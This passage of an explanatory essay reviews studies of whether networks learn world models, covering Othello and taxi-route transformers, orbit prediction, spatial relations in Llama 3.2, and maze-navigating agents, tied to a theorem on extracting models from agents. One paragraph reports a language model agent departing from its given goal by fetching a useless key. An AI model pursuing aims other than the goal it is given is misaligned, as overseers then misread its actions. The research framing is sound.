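Most of the experimental evidence comes from small networks that learned to predict sequences in a world whose rules the researchers knew. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a network on lists of Othello moves, and it learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Neel Nanda and others later found that a weighted sum of the activity was enough to read the board, if pieces were classified as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

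This was good evidence for a state representation, but it did not settle whether the network kept track of one consistent board. The share of legal moves among its predictions is a poor test of that. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so a program that ignores the position and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

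A network that predicts exactly which moves are legal after every possible sequence has provably recovered the rules. But a network can be nearly right about the next move while getting the rules almost completely wrong.

Their alternative is to compare longer continuations. Two orders of play that lead to the same board must allow the same continuations, and two different boards must eventually allow different ones. They applied this test to two of the 2022 Othello networks. The one trained on randomly generated games did well. The one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it.

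*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks a little further on a few examples, and tested whether each network gave the same label to different move orders that reach the same board. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 after learning to predict Othello moves, while an identical network that had not learned to predict moves scored 0.71. Networks trained to draw the board often drew it wrong, but their drawings still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

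### The taxi network

In the best-known of these experiments, Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented the streets of Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "east, north". The researchers took the starting points and destinations from records of taxi rides, but generated the routes themselves. They trained one network on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

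The networks were very good at the task. Given pairs of places that they hadn't seen together, they produced valid routes between 96 and 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers could also usually tell from a network's activity which intersection the route had reached. They then forced detours on the networks by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with another legal one:

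| Training routes | Consistency at the same place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network's training examples averaged about 40 tokens, so with a detour at one turn in a hundred, roughly a third of the routes would contain at least one. Roughly a third of all routes failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most routes that contained one fail.

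The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, even for the network trained on random wandering, which handled detours well. Occasional slips don't explain that network's map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. An incoherent map and a failure to cope with detours are related problems, but a network can have the first without the second.

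### Why the taxi network doesn't refute the theorem

The taxi network is consistent with Theorem 1, even though it takes a destination as input, is competent at about 21 million pairs of starting point and destination, and has a bad map. All its goals are of one kind, "eventually be at this place", and have depth one, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem also requires competence at goals that prescribe actions along the way. "Turn east now, and then eventually reach the station" is a goal of depth two, and it amounts to a detour announced in advance. The network's input had no place for such a goal. The forced detours are the nearest equivalent, and the network trained on shortest routes failed them. By the theorem's contrapositive, an agent from which no accurate map can be extracted must do badly at some goals of sufficient depth, and the failures on detours suggest that these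 include goals that prescribe actions along the way.

The match isn't exact, because the theorem applies to an agent that takes all its own actions. An agent could meet its conditions and still go wrong after someone else chose an action for it. In practice, an agent that could follow any detour it was told to take would probably cope with most detours forced on it.

The experiment does show that a network can predict well without having a coherent model. Sutskever's argument requires good predictions everywhere, including after sequences that rarely occur in the training text. The three networks differed mainly in their training data. A driver who always takes the shortest route sees only a small part of what can happen in a city, while one who wanders sees much more of it.

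In a 2026 follow-up, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues changed the training method instead. They trained networks on the shortest routes to predict several turns at once, expecting this to make a network treat two histories alike when they lead to the same future. Predicting up to eight turns ahead, with extra terms to keep the intermediate steps realistic, raised the share of valid routes from 69.2 to 73.3 per cent when detours replaced 1 per cent of turns. The consistency score rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Both gains were small, whereas training on wandering routes had raised the share of valid routes to 99 per cent.

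They also found a side effect of predicting further ahead. Suppose the training data contain the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. A network that learns to predict two steps ahead becomes more likely to go from A to D, a step that is not in the training data, because C and D both lead to E.

### Orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, but its force predictions were poor.

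Vafa and colleagues next trained the transformer on forces in 10,000 systems and had a program search for a formula that summarised its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time. They conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

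Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to make its predictions more stable. They then varied how much of the past its input covered.

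When the network was given 100 past positions, a weighted sum of its activity predicted the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, it predicted the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999. The first network had apparently learned Kepler's description of planetary motion, in which planets follow ellipses, and the second Newton's, in which forces determine how they move.

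The follow-up is a weaker defense than it may seem. Its solar systems all had the same strength of gravity, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. The researchers also read the force from the network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues had retrained their network on a new task. But the result shows that a network can fail a test for one model because it has learned another. The Kepler network even made the better predictions over long stretches.

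The theorem doesn't apply to any of these networks, because they only make predictions and don't act. A network can predict a planet's path from an ellipse alone, because its predictions don't affect the path. A pilot who wants to change a spacecraft's orbit has to know how thrust will affect it, because an ellipse fitted to the past is of little use once the engine fires.

### Tests on language models themselves

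Full-sized language models have had fewer such tests. In 2024 Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, models often gave different answers about which further clues could follow, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 for consistency. Those models are long out of date, so the scores don't show how current ones would do, though the same method would work on them.

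Tehenan and colleagues studied the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.2, as it read sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They could identify the relation between the objects almost perfectly from weighted sums of this activity, and adding the pattern for a relation to the activity steered the model's output towards that relation. In a three-dimensional summary of the activity, the direction for "above and right" nearly matched the sum of the directions for "above" and "right", with a similarity of 0.99, but in the full activity the similarity was only about 0.39. Finding the relation inside the model also shows less than finding an Othello board that no one had described to it, because the sentence states the relation. And the relations are static, so this is at most a representation of state.

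The closest thing to a goal-based test is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating small mazes shown to it in full as text. The mazes were simple enough to calculate the best move at every step. The model's moves got worse as the mazes became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

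The study also shows that a language model can depart from the goal it is given. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed it was trying to reach the exit would misread those moves.

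The researchers found a coarse map of the maze inside the network, with the approximate positions of the agent and the exit, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. They didn't try to recover the transition probabilities from the model's choices, but in these mazes there was little to recover, since the prompt contained the map and moves never failed by chance.

### What an extraction test would need

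No one appears to have published results from running the theorem's extraction procedure on a language model, though the test would be fairly simple to set up. The tester would need an environment whose probabilities appear in neither the prompt nor the training text, such as a simulated warehouse where the tester chooses how often the lift comes. Otherwise the model could be repeating probabilities it had read in the prompt or remembered from training.

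The model's experience matters too. If it can see a written record of its last hundred presses, it only needs to count them. A harder test would train it by rewarding deliveries, some of which depend on the lift, and then give it the probe goals without showing it a record. This would also extend the experiments by Richens and colleagues, which only tested agents that planned with explicit models.

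Language models have an advantage over the warehouse robot because they can write a short program to do the arithmetic behind a probe goal. A wrong answer would then be more likely to come from a wrong probability. The tester could also ask the model how often the lift comes and check whether its answer matches the frequency implied by its bets.

Random output makes the test slower. Arghal and colleagues found that once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability of that answer is close to 1, so they couldn't read the model's probabilities for "press" and "wait" directly. They had to run the model many times and count how often it chose each. With 100 presses, the tester needs seven probe goals to find the switch. At 20 runs per goal, that is 140 runs to estimate one probability. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities, which would take 280,000 runs,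 though each run can stop at the first action.

The tester would also have to let some runs finish, to check that the model follows through on its bets. Rewording the goals and swapping the opening actions would help catch a model that responds to the phrasing.

### Models that write the simulator out

Some agents have an explicit world model. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes two web-browsing agents, WebDreamer and WebEvolver, that call a simulator to predict how a website will respond before they act. This improves their deliberation but takes extra computing, and the simulator's predictions may not suit the agent. The paper instead trains an agent to make such predictions internally, with no separate simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* considers both arrangements. Its model simulates seven kinds of environment, including websites, terminals and Android phones, by reasoning at length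 in words about what would happen next. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), which also cites the theorem, references WorldCoder, an agent that builds its world model by writing code.

The theorem is hardly needed to show that these systems contain a model. The useful questions are whether the model is accurate and whether the agent uses it, and both are easier to answer here than for a model hidden in a network's activity. If an agent has written a program in which the lift comes with probability 0.3, a person can read the number, change it and see whether the agent's choices change to match.

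The world model then belongs to the whole system. The network that wrote it may not hold the figure 0.3 anywhere in its weights, since it could have copied that figure from a manual. An agent that gets its simulator from another company is in the same position as the robot that sends every goal to the lift company's computer.

A simulator can also be useful without being accurate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two systems in which a language model predicts the results of proposed experiments, so that another model can learn from the predictions without running every experiment. One of them, WMRL, repeatedly runs some real experiments and rescales the predictions to match, without changing their order. If the simulator predicts 0.9 for one proposal and 0.8 for another when the true figures are 0.3 and 0.1, the rescaling can correct both, but it can't fix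 a wrong ranking. The other system, LM2LM, adds the results of a few of the highest-rated proposals to the records its simulator uses to make predictions.
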